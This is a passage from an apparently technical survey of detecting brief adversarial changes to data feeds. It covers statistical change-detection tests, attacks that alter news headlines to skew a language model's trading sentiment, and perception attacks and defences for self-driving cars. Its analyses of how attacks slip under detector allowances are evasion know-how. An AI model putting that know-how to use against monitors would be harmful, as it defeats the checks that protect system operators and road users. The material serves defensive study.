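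The limit on cash matters here. The headline-trading program sets each share's position from that day's combined score. If it always had enough cash to follow the scores, both runs would hold the same shares again once the weekly average was clean, and the gap in value would then stay at about the same percentage.

The simulation in the headline experiment limited the available capital, so one changed trade could have led to others. The losses were too large to have come directly from the missed news, which suggests that this limit mattered, but Rizvani and colleagues do not report which trades changed.

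If the holdings stay different, the gap between the runs tends to widen with time. Suppose the two runs' daily returns typically differ by 0.25 points, in a random direction. The typical gap then grows with the square root of the number of days, reaching about 1.1 points after 20 trading days and 4.3 after 290. An early attack therefore has more time to produce a large difference, whether a loss or a gain.

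The largest loss and the largest gain from look-alike characters both came from attacks in the first month of the 14-month simulation, which fits this pattern. Two trials are weak evidence, but Rizvani and colleagues tested every date with news, so they could check the pattern by plotting the change in return against the attack date.

### Why two different edits caused the same worst loss

Look-alike characters and hidden text had the same maximum loss, in both cases from altering Tesla's headlines of 28 February 2024, although the two edits usually shift the sentiment score by different amounts. On the August day described above, hidden text lowered Nvidia's weekly average by 0.20, while losing the day's headlines would have lowered it by less than 0.1. The identical maximum losses suggest that the loss does not depend directly on the size of the shift.

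Both edits probably stopped the same purchase, because its clean score was only just above the threshold. If they also led to the same decisions on the other six days of the average, the two altered runs would have been identical to the end. The size of the edit would have determined only whether the decision changed, and the cost would have come from that decision and the trades that followed. Rizvani and colleagues do not give a cause, but comparing the orders from the two runs would show whether this explanation is right.

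Their other results give this some support. For each of the nine other language models, the largest losses from the two edits differ by only 0.1 to 1.2 points. But the size of the shift in sentiment does matter over many days, because a larger shift can reverse more decisions. Attacks on Nvidia's headlines caused an average loss of 1.7 points with look-alike characters and 3.2 points with hidden text. Across all ten companies, however, look-alike characters caused slightly larger losses on average, so a larger shift in sentiment does not reliably lead to a larger loss.

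A threshold also changes when it is best to attack. Lin and colleagues' attacker waits until the agent strongly prefers one action, because a mistake then does the most harm. It can still reverse the choice by designing a change for that exact image. A one-day headline edit shifts the trading score only slightly, so it can reverse a decision only when the score was already near the threshold. By the program's estimate, buying and not buying are then worth about the same, so the immediate loss should usually be small. Most of the damage comes later and depends on future prices, which an attacker could not predict even with the program's exact score.

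## How much statistical evidence a brief change leaves

A defender can use the values in a feed to decide whether someone has altered them, without knowing how much harm the attack will do. Statisticians treat this as a choice between two probability distributions, f_0 for clean observations and f_1 for observations during an attack. An observation can be a raw price or sensor reading, but it is often a residual, the difference between the value received and the value predicted from earlier inputs or another source.

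In the simplest example, clean residuals follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attack raises the mean to μ. If μ is 1, the attack raises each residual by one standard deviation. The two distributions then overlap heavily, and a residual of 1.2 would be ordinary with or without an attack.

### Likelihood ratios and KL divergence

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation x points to an attack:

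ℓ(x) = f_1(x) / f_0(x).

In the Gaussian example, its logarithm is

ln ℓ(x) = μx − μ²/2.

If μ is 1, a residual of 2 has a log-likelihood ratio of 1.5, so it is about 4.5 times as probable during an attack as on a clean feed. A residual of 0 gives −0.5, which favours a clean feed. When observations are independent, a defender can add their log-likelihood ratios to get the total evidence.

KL divergence is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation during an attack. In the Gaussian example it is μ²/2, which is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation, 2 for a shift of two and 8 for a shift of four. Doubling the size of a change therefore quadruples the average evidence per observation. Individual observations vary, and with a shift of one standard deviation, 31 per cent of altered observations are more probable under the clean distribution than under the altered one. If an attacker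 finds a harmful change that leaves the distribution unchanged, the KL divergence is zero and no test of these values can do better than chance.

### False alarms and average run length

A detector raises an alarm when the evidence passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms, so statisticians usually compare detectors at the same average run length, the mean number of clean observations before a false alarm.

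The time a given run length takes depends on the feed. One share takes about 40 years to produce 10,000 closing prices. A portfolio of 38 shares produces as many in about a year, and a camera at 30 frames a second records 10,000 frames in under six minutes.

Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2023) point out in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* that a bad detector can also have a high average run length. Suppose a detector stays silent for the first 10,000 observations and then raises an alarm almost at once. Its average run length is above 10,000, but a false alarm is nearly certain as soon as the silence ends. They instead limit the probability of a false alarm within the next m observations, given that none has occurred so far, and require the limit to hold at every point. If the chance of a false alarm is the same at every step, each measure can be calculated from the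 other, and a limit of 0.1 per cent over any ten observations corresponds to an average run length of about 10,000.

### CUSUM and changes that last

The standard test for a lasting change is CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which dates from 1954. It keeps a running total of the log-likelihood ratios and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1}) + ln ℓ_t, with S_0 = 0.

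The detector raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold b. Suppose μ is 1 and the first five residuals are 0.3, −0.8, 1.6, 0.9 and 2.1. Their log-likelihood ratios are −0.2, −1.3, 1.1, 0.4 and 1.6. The first two would each take the total below zero, so the detector resets it to zero both times. The next three raise it to 1.1, 1.5 and 3.1. Without these resets, the final total would be only 1.6, and after a long clean period the total would be so far below zero that even a large attack could not raise it to the threshold.

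If the observations are independent and the defender knows both distributions, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any test with the same average run length. Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022), in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, give the approximate size of that delay for long run lengths:

average delay ≈ ln(average run length) / KL divergence.

For a run length of 10,000, the numerator is 9.21. A shift of one standard deviation supplies 0.5 per observation, so detection takes about 18 observations. (A more exact approximation for the Gaussian case gives 15, because a threshold of 9.21 is slightly higher than this run length requires.)

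Because of the logarithm, the evidence required grows much more slowly than the average run length. Limiting a camera to one false alarm a day means raising the average run length 260-fold, from 10,000 frames to about 2.6 million. The evidence required rises only from 9.21 to 14.8, or from about 18 frames to 30 if the frames are independent.

Small shifts take much longer to detect. In *Sequential detection of a temporary change in multivariate time series*, Watson, Septier and colleagues (2021) show an example in which CUSUM detects a shift of 0.1 standard deviations after 51 observations. But those observations supply only about 0.26 units of evidence on average, so an alarm that early needs either luck or a low threshold. At a run length of 10,000, the same formula gives a delay of about 1,800 observations.

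### When a late alarm counts as a miss

Average delay is a sensible measure when a change lasts. If a factory machine goes out of adjustment, it spoils more goods every hour, and an alarm at any time saves the rest. Average delay can also suit some temporary changes, such as Sokolov and colleagues' example of air or water pollution, which is still worth detecting after it has ended. But it does not suit an attack that the defender has to catch before the system acts.

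A five-step attack with a shift of one standard deviation raises CUSUM's total by about 2.5. Once the feed is clean again, the total falls by about 0.5 a step until it nears zero. Unusually high observations may still trigger an alarm during the attack or just after it, but a typical attack of this kind ends with the total far below the threshold.

The alternative is to count only alarms that meet a deadline. If the attack begins at step v and an alarm is useful for ξ observations, an alarm at step T succeeds if

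v ≤ T < v + ξ.

The defender then looks for the test most likely to succeed at a given rate of false alarms. For a program that receives a closing price and places its order before the next one arrives, ξ is 1. If a program waits five steps before acting but the attack lasts only one, the other four observations are clean and add no evidence of the attack. The amount of useful evidence therefore depends on whichever is shorter, the attack or the time before the system acts.

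### The Shewhart test on one observation

The Shewhart test, which comes from industrial quality control, compares the likelihood ratio of the latest observation with a fixed threshold and ignores everything earlier. When only an alarm on the first altered observation counts, the test is exactly optimal, meaning that no other test with the same average run length, even one that uses the whole history, is more likely to raise that alarm. The proof again requires independent observations and known distributions.

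In the Gaussian example, the test raises an alarm when a residual exceeds a threshold z. The average run length is 1 divided by the probability that a clean residual exceeds z, so a run length of 10,000 requires a z of 3.72. The defender needs to know the direction of the change but not its size, because the same z is best for every positive μ.

The table gives the chance of catching a change that lasts one observation.

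| Size of the change (standard deviations) | Average run length 100 (%) | 1,000 (%) | 10,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 37 | 14 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 75 | 46 | 24 |
| 4 | 95 | 82 | 61 |
| 5 | 99.6 | 97 | 90 |

If the attacker could move the value either up or down, the defender has to test for changes in both directions. At a run length of 10,000, this raises the threshold to 3.89 and lowers the chance of detecting a change of four standard deviations from 61 to 54 per cent.

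CUSUM does much worse on such changes if the defender designed it for small, lasting ones. With μ set to 1 and a run length of 10,000, its threshold is about 7.4. If the total starts at zero, a single residual must reach about 7.9 to trigger an alarm, more than twice the Shewhart threshold. A CUSUM designed for a shift of four standard deviations would react much faster, but the defender would have to expect a change of that size.

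### Tests for changes that last several observations

If an attack lasts exactly L observations, the natural test adds up the last L log-likelihood ratios and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold. This is the moving-sum test, or finite moving average. In the Gaussian example, it compares the average of the last L residuals with a threshold, so, as with the Shewhart test, the defender does not need to know the size of the change.

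The moving-sum test requires a good guess at how long the change will last. Altering a single value by four standard deviations shifts a sum of 16 residuals by only one of the sum's standard deviations. At a run length of 10,000, the test would have less than a 1 per cent chance of an alarm on the step when the value arrives, compared with 61 per cent for the Shewhart test. Sokolov and colleagues recommend setting the window to the shortest duration the defender expects.

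If the defender knows only the longest possible duration, M, a window-limited CUSUM is more suitable. At each step, it considers every run of at most M observations ending at that step and uses the run with the highest total. Both tests are based on picking the attack that best explains the data, but this does not make either exactly optimal.

Xie and colleagues use the name "window-limited CUSUM" for a different test. They estimate the unknown size of the change from a sliding window of recent data and put the estimate into the ordinary CUSUM formula. Their test is close to optimal for lasting changes when the run length is long. It is poorly suited to a change that lasts one observation, because the estimate used at that observation comes from earlier, clean ones.

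Sokolov and colleagues compared the tests on a shift of one standard deviation lasting 5 to 10 observations, with each duration equally likely. The table shows the percentage of shifts detected before they ended, when they started at the least favourable time. The run lengths are approximate, converted from the study's limits of 10, 1 and 0.1 per cent on false alarms over ten observations.

| Test | Run length about 95 (%) | About 1,000 (%) | About 10,000 (%) |
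|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 74.2 | 36.6 | 12.9 |
| Window-limited CUSUM | 74.4 | 39.5 | 17.3 |
| Moving sum | 72.9 | 38.4 | 15.6 |
| Moving sum with adjusted early thresholds | 76.7 | 41.8 | 16.7 |

The ordinary moving-sum test cannot raise an alarm until its first window is full, and the adjusted version removes this delay. The choice of test matters less than the false-alarm limit, since even the best test misses more than four-fifths of the changes at a run length of about 10,000. Longer changes are easier to find. With a similar false-alarm limit, the four tests detected between 28 and 33 per cent of changes lasting 7 to 15 observations.

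Another approach treats the duration as random. *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* proves that a modified CUSUM is exactly optimal for the least favourable starting time if the change has the same probability, ρ, of ending at each step. The modification only adds ln(1 − ρ), a negative number, to each log-likelihood ratio, so that old evidence counts for less. For a shift of two standard deviations lasting ten observations on average, this test detected 61 per cent of changes and the moving-sum test 50 per cent, with a false-alarm limit of 0.1 per cent over 20 observations. The moving-sum test did better when every change had the same known duration, but an attacker has no reason to choose durations that fit either assumption.

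### The truncated Shiryaev-Roberts test

In 2021, the best test for a fixed deadline longer than one observation was still an open problem. Tajer and Heydari solved one version of it in September 2026, in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*. Their test adds up the likelihood ratios for every starting time at which an alarm would still meet the deadline. With a deadline of two observations, the total is

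W_t = ℓ_t + ℓ_t · ℓ_{t−1}.

The first term covers an attack that began at the current step, and the second covers one that began one step earlier. If the last two likelihood ratios were 3 and then 4, W_t is 4 + 12 = 16. The older Shiryaev-Roberts test adds a term for every possible starting step since monitoring began. The truncated version leaves out attacks that began too long ago for an alarm to help.

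The optimal threshold depends on the most recent likelihood ratios, because a high ratio now also raises the next total and so makes it more worthwhile to wait for one more observation. For a given average run length, this threshold gives the test the highest possible chance of detecting an attack by the deadline, averaged over the times at which an attack might start while the detector is still running. Tajer and Heydari do not claim that the test is also best for the least favourable starting time when the deadline is two or more observations. With a deadline of one observation, it becomes the Shewhart test, which is optimal in both senses.

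The test used a shift of one standard deviation and a deadline of two observations. Each figure is the lowest success rate across five starting times.

| Test | Run length about 20 (%) | About 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated Shiryaev-Roberts | 45.5 | 19.2 |
| Shewhart | 45.2 | 17.6 |
| CUSUM | 43.2 | 9.9 |
| Classical Shiryaev-Roberts | not reported | 2.3 |

The new test's advantage over Shewhart is small here, so a defender might reasonably prefer the simpler test. The advantage is larger when no single observation can provide much evidence. Suppose an attack reduces the standard deviation of a sensor's readings from 1 to 0.2. No reading can then be more than five times as probable during the attack as before it, so two readings add at most 2 ln 5, or about 3.2, to CUSUM's total. If the threshold is higher than that and the total starts at zero, CUSUM cannot raise an alarm in time.

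The varying threshold also takes a lot of computation to find in advance. If the defender allows 100 possible values for each likelihood ratio, a deadline of two observations requires a table of 100 entries, and a deadline of five requires 100 million. Tajer and Heydari consider exact computation practical for two observations and perhaps three. For long deadlines, they prove that a fixed threshold does almost as well if the deadline exceeds ln(average run length) / KL divergence by some margin.

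In the Gaussian example, this quantity is again 18 observations, but reaching it does not guarantee detection. The total evidence by then averages 9 with a standard deviation of about 4.2, so the chance that it ends above 9.21 is close to one half.

### How duration and size trade off

A Gaussian change of size μ that lasts N observations leaves, on average, a total of Nμ²/2 units of evidence. A change half as large therefore has to last four times as long to leave the same evidence. Each attack in the table leaves 8 units. The last two columns assume an average run length of at least 10,000 and a moving-sum window that matches the attack's duration.

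| Duration (observations) | Size (standard deviations) | Caught on the first observation by a Shewhart test (%) | Caught by the end by a moving-sum test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 61 | 61 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.3 | at least 61 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.3 | at least 61 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 0.06 | at least 61 |

The attacks are about equally easy to detect by the time they end, but not by the time the system first acts. If one altered observation is enough to cause the harm, the attacker can stop there. A single observation shifted by one standard deviation leaves 0.5 units of evidence instead of 8.

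The false closing price of 100.50 leaves even less evidence. If the share's daily price changes have a standard deviation of 1.5 per cent, an error of 0.5 per cent is a shift of one-third of a standard deviation, which supplies about 0.06 units of evidence. A Shewhart test with a run length of 10,000 would catch it about once in 2,800 attempts. The error would have to recur in each day's price change for about 166 days to supply 9.21 units.

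The return to the correct price makes the next apparent daily change too low by about 0.5 percentage points, which doubles the total evidence to about 0.11 units. This extra evidence arrives only after the program has placed its order.

### One attack among 25,000 prices

Even a detector that rarely raises false alarms can raise more of them than real ones if attacks are rare enough. Rizvani and colleagues' price experiment covered 38 shares over 666 days, or 25,308 combinations of share and day. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would raise about 253 false alarms over that data, against perhaps one real attack.

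That count is based on every day being a trading day. There were more likely about 460 trading days, which lowers the number of false alarms to about 175 but hardly changes the problem.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also the chance of catching the attack. The table assumes 25,308 observations and a single attack of four standard deviations on one share on one day.

| False-alarm rate | Expected false alarms | Chance of catching the attack (%) | Share of alarms that are real (%) |
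|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 253 | 95 | 0.4 |
| 0.1% | 25 | 82 | 3 |
| 0.01% | 2.5 | 61 | 19 |

For a change of one standard deviation, the share of real alarms is below 0.2 per cent in all three cases.

Bayes' rule, which combines evidence with prior odds, gives the same result. If one price in 25,308 is false, the likelihood ratio must be about 25,000, or about 10.1 units of evidence, before a given price is as likely to be false as genuine. A residual of about 4.5 would be enough if the defender expected a change of four standard deviations. If the defender expected a change of one, the residual would have to be about 10.6, which an attack of that size would practically never produce.

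Whether 253 false alarms are too many depends on how easily each one can be checked. Comparing a closing price with the published figure takes almost no effort, but a person can't check a frame of video before a car has to act on it.

Combining the evidence from all 38 shares would not help much when only one price is false. Watson and colleagues compared two ways of combining CUSUM totals from ten sensors. Taking the highest total detected a change faster when it affected one or two sensors, while adding the totals was faster when it affected three or more. If an attacker alters one share's price, the defender has no reason to add the totals, because the other 37 shares contribute only noise.

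### When normal data do not fit the model

All these guarantees depend on knowing the distribution of clean data. Tajer and Heydari note that a test built on estimated distributions generally loses its exact guarantees. The loss can be severe, depending on the kind of error.

Financial data often have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values occur far more often than a normal distribution predicts. Suppose clean residuals follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of heavy tails, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. A Shewhart threshold of 3.72 then gives an average run length of about 260 instead of 10,000. The defender would have to raise the threshold to 12.8 to restore the run length to 10,000, and the chance of catching a change of four standard deviations would fall from 61 to 0.03 per cent.

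A test designed for the heavy-tailed distribution would do better, but the shape of the clean data would still be the main obstacle. With this distribution, no residual can be more than 322 times as probable during the attack as on a clean feed, so at a run length of 10,000 no single-observation test can catch the attack more than 3.2 per cent of the time.

If the feed's normal level drifts up by half a standard deviation and the defender does not update the model, the Shewhart test's average run length falls from 10,000 to about 1,600. For a CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard deviation, it falls to about 73, because the test adds up the same small error at every step. If instead the standard deviation rises by half, as it easily can in a volatile market, the Shewhart test's average run length falls to about 150.

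Real observations are also rarely independent. Successive video frames show nearly the same scene, so 30 frames may contain little more evidence than one. A defender can remove some of this dependence by forecasting each observation and testing the forecast errors, but then the detector is only as reliable as the forecast.

A defender can avoid assuming a normal distribution by setting the threshold from recorded clean data. But measuring a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 takes many times 10,000 observations, which would take centuries to collect from one share's closing prices. Pooling 38 shares shortens this to a decade or more, but shares tend to move together, so a single market shock can push many of them over the threshold on the same day.

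## Detectors that check inputs over time and across sources

A defender has to choose what to compare an input with before testing the residual, and a good choice can matter more than the statistical test. For example, a price that is 0.5 per cent too high stands out when compared with a correct copy of today's price, but looks like an ordinary day's movement when compared with yesterday's closing price. Some detectors compare an input with a prediction from earlier inputs, while others compare it with a second source or examine it alone for signs of tampering.

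### Predicting the next sensor reading

Control engineers use a model of a machine to predict its next sensor reading. In the simplest case, the prediction is

p_t = a · x_{t−1} + b · u_{t−1},

where x_{t−1} is the last estimate of the machine's state, u_{t−1} is the last command, and a and b are constants that describe how the machine behaves. If the sensor reports y_t, the detector raises an alarm when

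(y_t − p_t)² / σ²

exceeds a threshold. Here σ is the standard deviation of clean residuals.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20.0 metres a second and its last throttle command should add 0.1 within a tenth of a second, so the predicted speed is 20.1. If the speed sensor reports 20.9 and σ is 0.2, the residual is 0.8, or four standard deviations. The ratio is then 16, enough for an alarm at a threshold of 15. Because the prediction includes the command, a change that the system commanded does not cause an alarm.

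A false reading can also make the next genuine one look wrong. If the software moves its estimate halfway towards the false reading, it starts the next step from 20.5 instead of 20.1. With the same throttle command, it predicts 20.6, so a correct reading of 20.2 seems too low by two standard deviations. The software can avoid this by not updating its estimate after an alarm, but it will still update on false readings too close to its prediction to trigger one. The test also can't distinguish an attack from a sudden event that the model leaves out, such as a wheel slipping on ice.

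### Comparing one video frame with earlier ones

A video frame has too many pixels to predict with a simple formula, but most of its content also appears in the previous frame, slightly displaced. *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses this overlap to find altered frames. It estimates how each part of the picture moved between an earlier frame and the current one (the optical flow), then shifts the earlier frame's pixels accordingly to produce a substitute for the current frame. The defender runs the model on both the current frame and the substitute, and treats a large difference between the outputs as a sign of attack.

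This works because an adversarial change usually depends on exact pixel values. The substitute shows nearly the same scene but takes its pixels from an earlier frame, so it doesn't contain the attacker's change. The method also worked when the attacker had altered the earlier frames separately, probably because moving their pixels disrupted those changes too.

Xiao and colleagues report detection rates above 95 per cent on several tasks, including locating objects and estimating people's poses. The figures in their supplement are AUCs, which measure how often the detector gives a randomly chosen altered frame a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC doesn't show how many false alarms the detector raises at a particular threshold.

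Larger changes were harder to detect, contrary to the rule in the previous section. For object detection with one earlier frame, the AUC fell from 98.3 to 83.5 per cent as the maximum change to a pixel rose from 2 to 32 brightness levels out of 255. With five earlier frames, it fell only from 99.9 to about 95 per cent. The detector measures how much two outputs disagree, not the size of the change. A larger change may distort the estimate of movement enough to affect the substitute frame too.

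According to the supplement, the program checks object detection by comparing the positions of the boxes that the model draws around objects, but it ignores their labels. This comparison would miss an attack that changed a label from "stop sign" to "speed limit" and left the box in place.

Xiao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to fool the model on the real frame and its substitutes at once. The detection rate hardly changed. But Man, Muller and colleagues, whose work on PercepGuard is discussed below, point out that this defence assumes small changes to pixels. A visible patch that works in any position can move naturally from frame to frame and keep the outputs consistent. A phantom stop sign should cause disagreement in its first few frames, because the earlier frames do not contain it, and then look like any other sign.

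Later detectors use related ideas. *PAT* (2021) trains a detector on artificial disturbances, so the defender needs no examples of real attacks. The detector was tested on attacks that included some affecting only part of a video's frames, and it took an average of 0.01 seconds per video. *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (2019) compares adjacent frames and then tries to remove the disturbance. Still, *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (2025) describes research on defences for video as "notably lacking".

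A language model can also do the comparison. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) describes Hudson, a driving program whose language model reads seven frames of data at a time. In one example, the first three frames contain a stop sign, and from the fourth onwards the attacker changes its label to a speed limit. Hudson detects the inconsistency and slows down. This single example doesn't establish an error rate, and the detection depends on the three clean frames. If the attacker changed the label as soon as the sign came into view, Hudson would have no earlier label to compare with the false one.

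### Checking whether an object moves like its label

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that checks a model's labels against movement instead of pixels. An attacker might mount a screen on the back of a car so that the vehicle behind classifies the car as a person. But the box around the car would still be wide and move at the speed of traffic, which doesn't fit the label.

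A program called PercepGuard takes the sequence of boxes around a tracked object and uses a neural network to infer from the boxes alone what kind of object it is. If the answer differs from the object's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. On recorded drives, it raised false alarms for at most 5 per cent of objects. The table shows how many attacks it caught in different tests.

| Attack | Detected |
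|---|---|
| Patches by an attacker unaware of PercepGuard | 99% |
| Patches by an attacker who knows of it | 85.6% |
| The same, after adding speed data (simulated driving) | 99% |
| Patches on a real vehicle, shown by screen or projector | 43 of 45 |
| Slightly shifted boxes with the correct label | 4 of 400 |

An attacker who knows about PercepGuard can design a patch that changes the shape of the box as well as the label, so that a car gets a tall, narrow box like a person's. Man and colleagues responded by giving the network the speed of the camera's car and the object's speed relative to it, because an object moving as fast as traffic is unlikely to be a person even if its box is tall.

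The last row comes from *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024). In this attack, small shifts in a vehicle's box mislead the software that predicts where the vehicle will go next. PercepGuard looks for wrong labels, so it is a poor defence against this attack.

Other researchers also got weaker results with PercepGuard on attacks it was designed to catch. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) constructed 147 sequences in which a detector mistook cars for pedestrians, and PercepGuard achieved an F1 score of 0.781 on them. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. With equal numbers of attacks and clean tracks, PercepGuard's original rates of 99 per cent detection and 5 per cent false alarms would give about 0.97. *FlyTrap* (2025) cut detection to 2.8 per cent with an attack designed to remain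 consistent over time.

None of these results shows how well PercepGuard handles a very brief change. Man and colleagues assume that an attacker has to cause the wrong label in several consecutive frames to influence the car. In principle, a single false label on another car that the software has tracked for some time would also be inconsistent with that car's movement. But a phantom that has only just appeared has almost no track for PercepGuard to check.

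### Fake objects in lidar data

An attacker can make a nonexistent car appear directly ahead by sending false laser reflections to a lidar sensor, and the attack can be as short as a single scan. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) tests a detector on this kind of attack.

One program uses up to 20 earlier scans to predict an overhead map of the area, divided into small cells that are each labeled as vehicle, pedestrian, background or another category. When the object detector finds a car in the current scan, the program counts the labels of the cells beneath it. If "vehicle" is the most common, the program accepts the car. A fake car wasn't in the earlier scans, so most of its cells should be labeled background, which triggers an alarm.

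The researchers added fake objects to 362 scans, each about five to eight metres in front of the vehicle. They report a detection rate above 98 per cent for fake cars, but also a recall of 91 per cent. Recall usually means the same thing as detection rate, so it is safer to conclude that the program catches at least nine in ten. The program can process 41 scans a second, about twice the rate of the sensor that recorded their data.

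The check works less well for smaller objects. More than 80 per cent of the cells beneath the box had the right label for real vehicles, compared with more than 50 per cent for real pedestrians, so many real pedestrians may fail the test. Someone who steps out from behind a parked van also has no history, and a car that ignored every object without a history could hit them.

You et al. assume that the attacker knows how the detector works, but they tested only single-scan attacks. An attacker who kept a fake car in view for longer would put it into the earlier scans that the program uses for its prediction. A longer attack might therefore be harder to detect with this method than a brief one.

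### Comparing independent sources

A second source can expose a change that a prediction would miss. Measured against the share's own daily movements, a price error of 0.5 per cent supplied only about 0.06 units of evidence. If the owner buys the same closing price from two vendors whose figures normally differ with a standard deviation of 0.05 per cent, the same error is ten standard deviations and supplies 50 units. The owner can then detect it before the program trades, without forecasting the share's price.

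With two vendors, the owner can tell that the prices disagree but not which is correct. With a third, the owner can tell which is correct if the attacker has altered only one feed. The vendors must also be independent, because if two of them buy their data from the same company, an attacker who alters that company's feed changes both prices equally. The owner also has to allow for prices that disagree without an attack, which can happen when vendors adjust for dividends differently or use different closing times.

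A car with a camera and a radar can make the same kind of comparison, but it is harder to decide what the car should do when they disagree. In the phantom-pedestrian test of Nassi and colleagues, the Tesla's other sensors should have found nothing, yet it braked. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss a real pedestrian 1 per cent of the time, independently. A car that brakes when either sensor detects someone misses 0.01 per cent of pedestrians, while one that brakes only when both do misses about 2 per cent. If either sensor can trigger braking, an attacker can stop the car by fooling one of them. Requiring both prevents that, but it lets an attacker hide a pedestrian by fooling one sensor, and the car misses about 200 times as many pedestrians when there is no attack.

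A detector can also compare images from several cameras. *AD²* (2026) trains a classifier on successive images from three cameras with overlapping views. If an attacker alters one camera's image, the overlapping parts should no longer match. But a false sign on a billboard would appear in all three images, which would still match.

Comparisons between sensors also depend on timing. A car travelling at 20 metres a second covers two metres in a tenth of a second, so a camera image and a lidar scan taken a tenth of a second apart will disagree even if both are genuine. An attacker can cause this disagreement by delaying one sensor's data. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025), delaying the lidar data by one frame reduced a standard score for detecting cars by up to 88.5 per cent. The system received only real measurements, so a detector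 that looked for false values in either sensor's data would find none.

### Short faults and short attacks

Sensors often give wrong readings without an attack. A GPS receiver loses its signal in a tunnel, and a wheel sensor gives the wrong speed when a tyre slips. If a detector treated each fault as an attack, its operators would soon learn to ignore it. *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults* (Park, Ivanov and colleagues, 2015) therefore allows each sensor a limited number of errors.

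They describe sensor i by three numbers: an error bound ε_i, a window of w_i readings, and the number of faulty readings e_i that the sensor may give within that window. The true value is unknown, so the detector compares sensors in pairs. At least one of two readings must be faulty if

|y_i − y_j| > ε_i + ε_j.

The detector counts these disagreements and raises an alarm if the number within the shorter of the two windows exceeds e_i + e_j. If the allowances are correct, non-malicious faults cannot cause an alarm.

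The researchers tested this on a small robot vehicle with a speed sensor on each side and a GPS receiver, taking ten readings a second. They set the allowances from four minutes of driving on grass, asphalt and snow. They then took data from 17 further drives and added errors to one sensor's readings throughout each drive, either a constant 0.8 metres a second or a random amount between 0 and 0.8. In the table, a window of one reading represents an older method that allows no faults but uses wider error bounds. The last column follows from the researchers' settings and assumes that no ordinary faults occur at the same time.

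| Window (readings) | False alarms (% of tests) | Constant error detected (%) | Random error detected (%) | Longest GPS attack that cannot cause an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 62.7 | 4.9 | none |
| 10 | 0.64 | 99.7 | 36.1 | 0.4 seconds |
| 50 | 0 | 100 | 93.3 | 2.0 seconds |
| 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 4.6 seconds |

Longer windows gave better results in the researchers' tests because every attack lasted for the whole drive, but they make brief attacks harder to detect. With a window of 50, the detector allows each wheel sensor to be wrong 11 times and the GPS receiver 9 times, so an alarm requires at least 21 disagreements between them. An attacker could falsify 20 consecutive GPS readings by any amount without triggering an alarm.

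The attacker can use the wheel sensor's allowance as well as the GPS receiver's, because the detector cannot identify which of the two is wrong. The allowance also renews, so an attacker could falsify 20 of every 50 readings indefinitely if the sensors are otherwise accurate.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may imitate short faults, but leave detecting such attacks to future work. They did test an attacker who knows the other sensors' readings and chooses false values to create as much uncertainty as possible without standing out. The detector raised an alarm in less than 0.5 per cent of tests at every window length.

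A smaller allowance would shorten the time an attacker has but cause more false alarms. *Adaptive Transient Fault Model for Sensor Attack Detection* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2016) addresses part of this problem by adapting the allowance to the system's operating mode. For example, a vehicle could allow more wheel-sensor errors on snow than on dry asphalt. This would help only if the attacker could not wait for snow, when the allowance is larger.

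The system can also reject a reading without first determining whether the sensor is under attack. If three speed sensors report 1.00, 1.02 and 1.80 metres a second, it can use the middle value, 1.02, for that step, whatever caused the 1.80 reading.

### Examining one input alone

A detector that needs neither a history nor a second source can react to the first false input. Nassi and colleagues designed one for phantom road signs, called GhostBusters. It consists of four small neural networks, each of which examines a different feature of a sign:

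- The context network looks at the surroundings, because real signs stand on posts and not in the middle of a road.
- The surface network looks for textures such as bricks or leaves showing through the image.
- The light network checks the brightness, because a projected sign gives off more light than a painted one reflects.
- The depth network examines how parts of the image move as the car approaches, so it does need an earlier frame.

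A fifth network combines their outputs. In tests, GhostBusters detected 99.4 per cent of phantom signs with no false alarms, taking about a thousandth of a second per sign. The test set had only 5,108 images, including the phantoms. Even if all of them had shown real signs, zero false alarms would be consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as one in 1,700.

The researchers collected the images of real signs at night and projected the phantoms onto nine surfaces. The results are therefore less informative about daylight or about a sign within a billboard advertisement, the arrangement that stopped the Tesla. The researchers also tried eight standard attack methods with full knowledge of the networks. The combined detector resisted these attacks better than any of the four networks alone, since one network can still detect a projection that another misses.

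*MirrorGuard* (2026) uses physical signs to detect a different attack, in which someone places a mirror to redirect a lidar's laser pulses so that a distant object seems to stand in the road. In recorded data, these reflections were only 14 to 17 per cent as bright as the normal background at the same distance. The researchers then simulated ten drives with an attacker who knew this and could make the reflection brighter. An unprotected vehicle stopped for the phantom, but a vehicle with MirrorGuard never did. The program also used other clues, including how long the phantom persisted, so it might do less well against a reflection that lasted only one or two scans.

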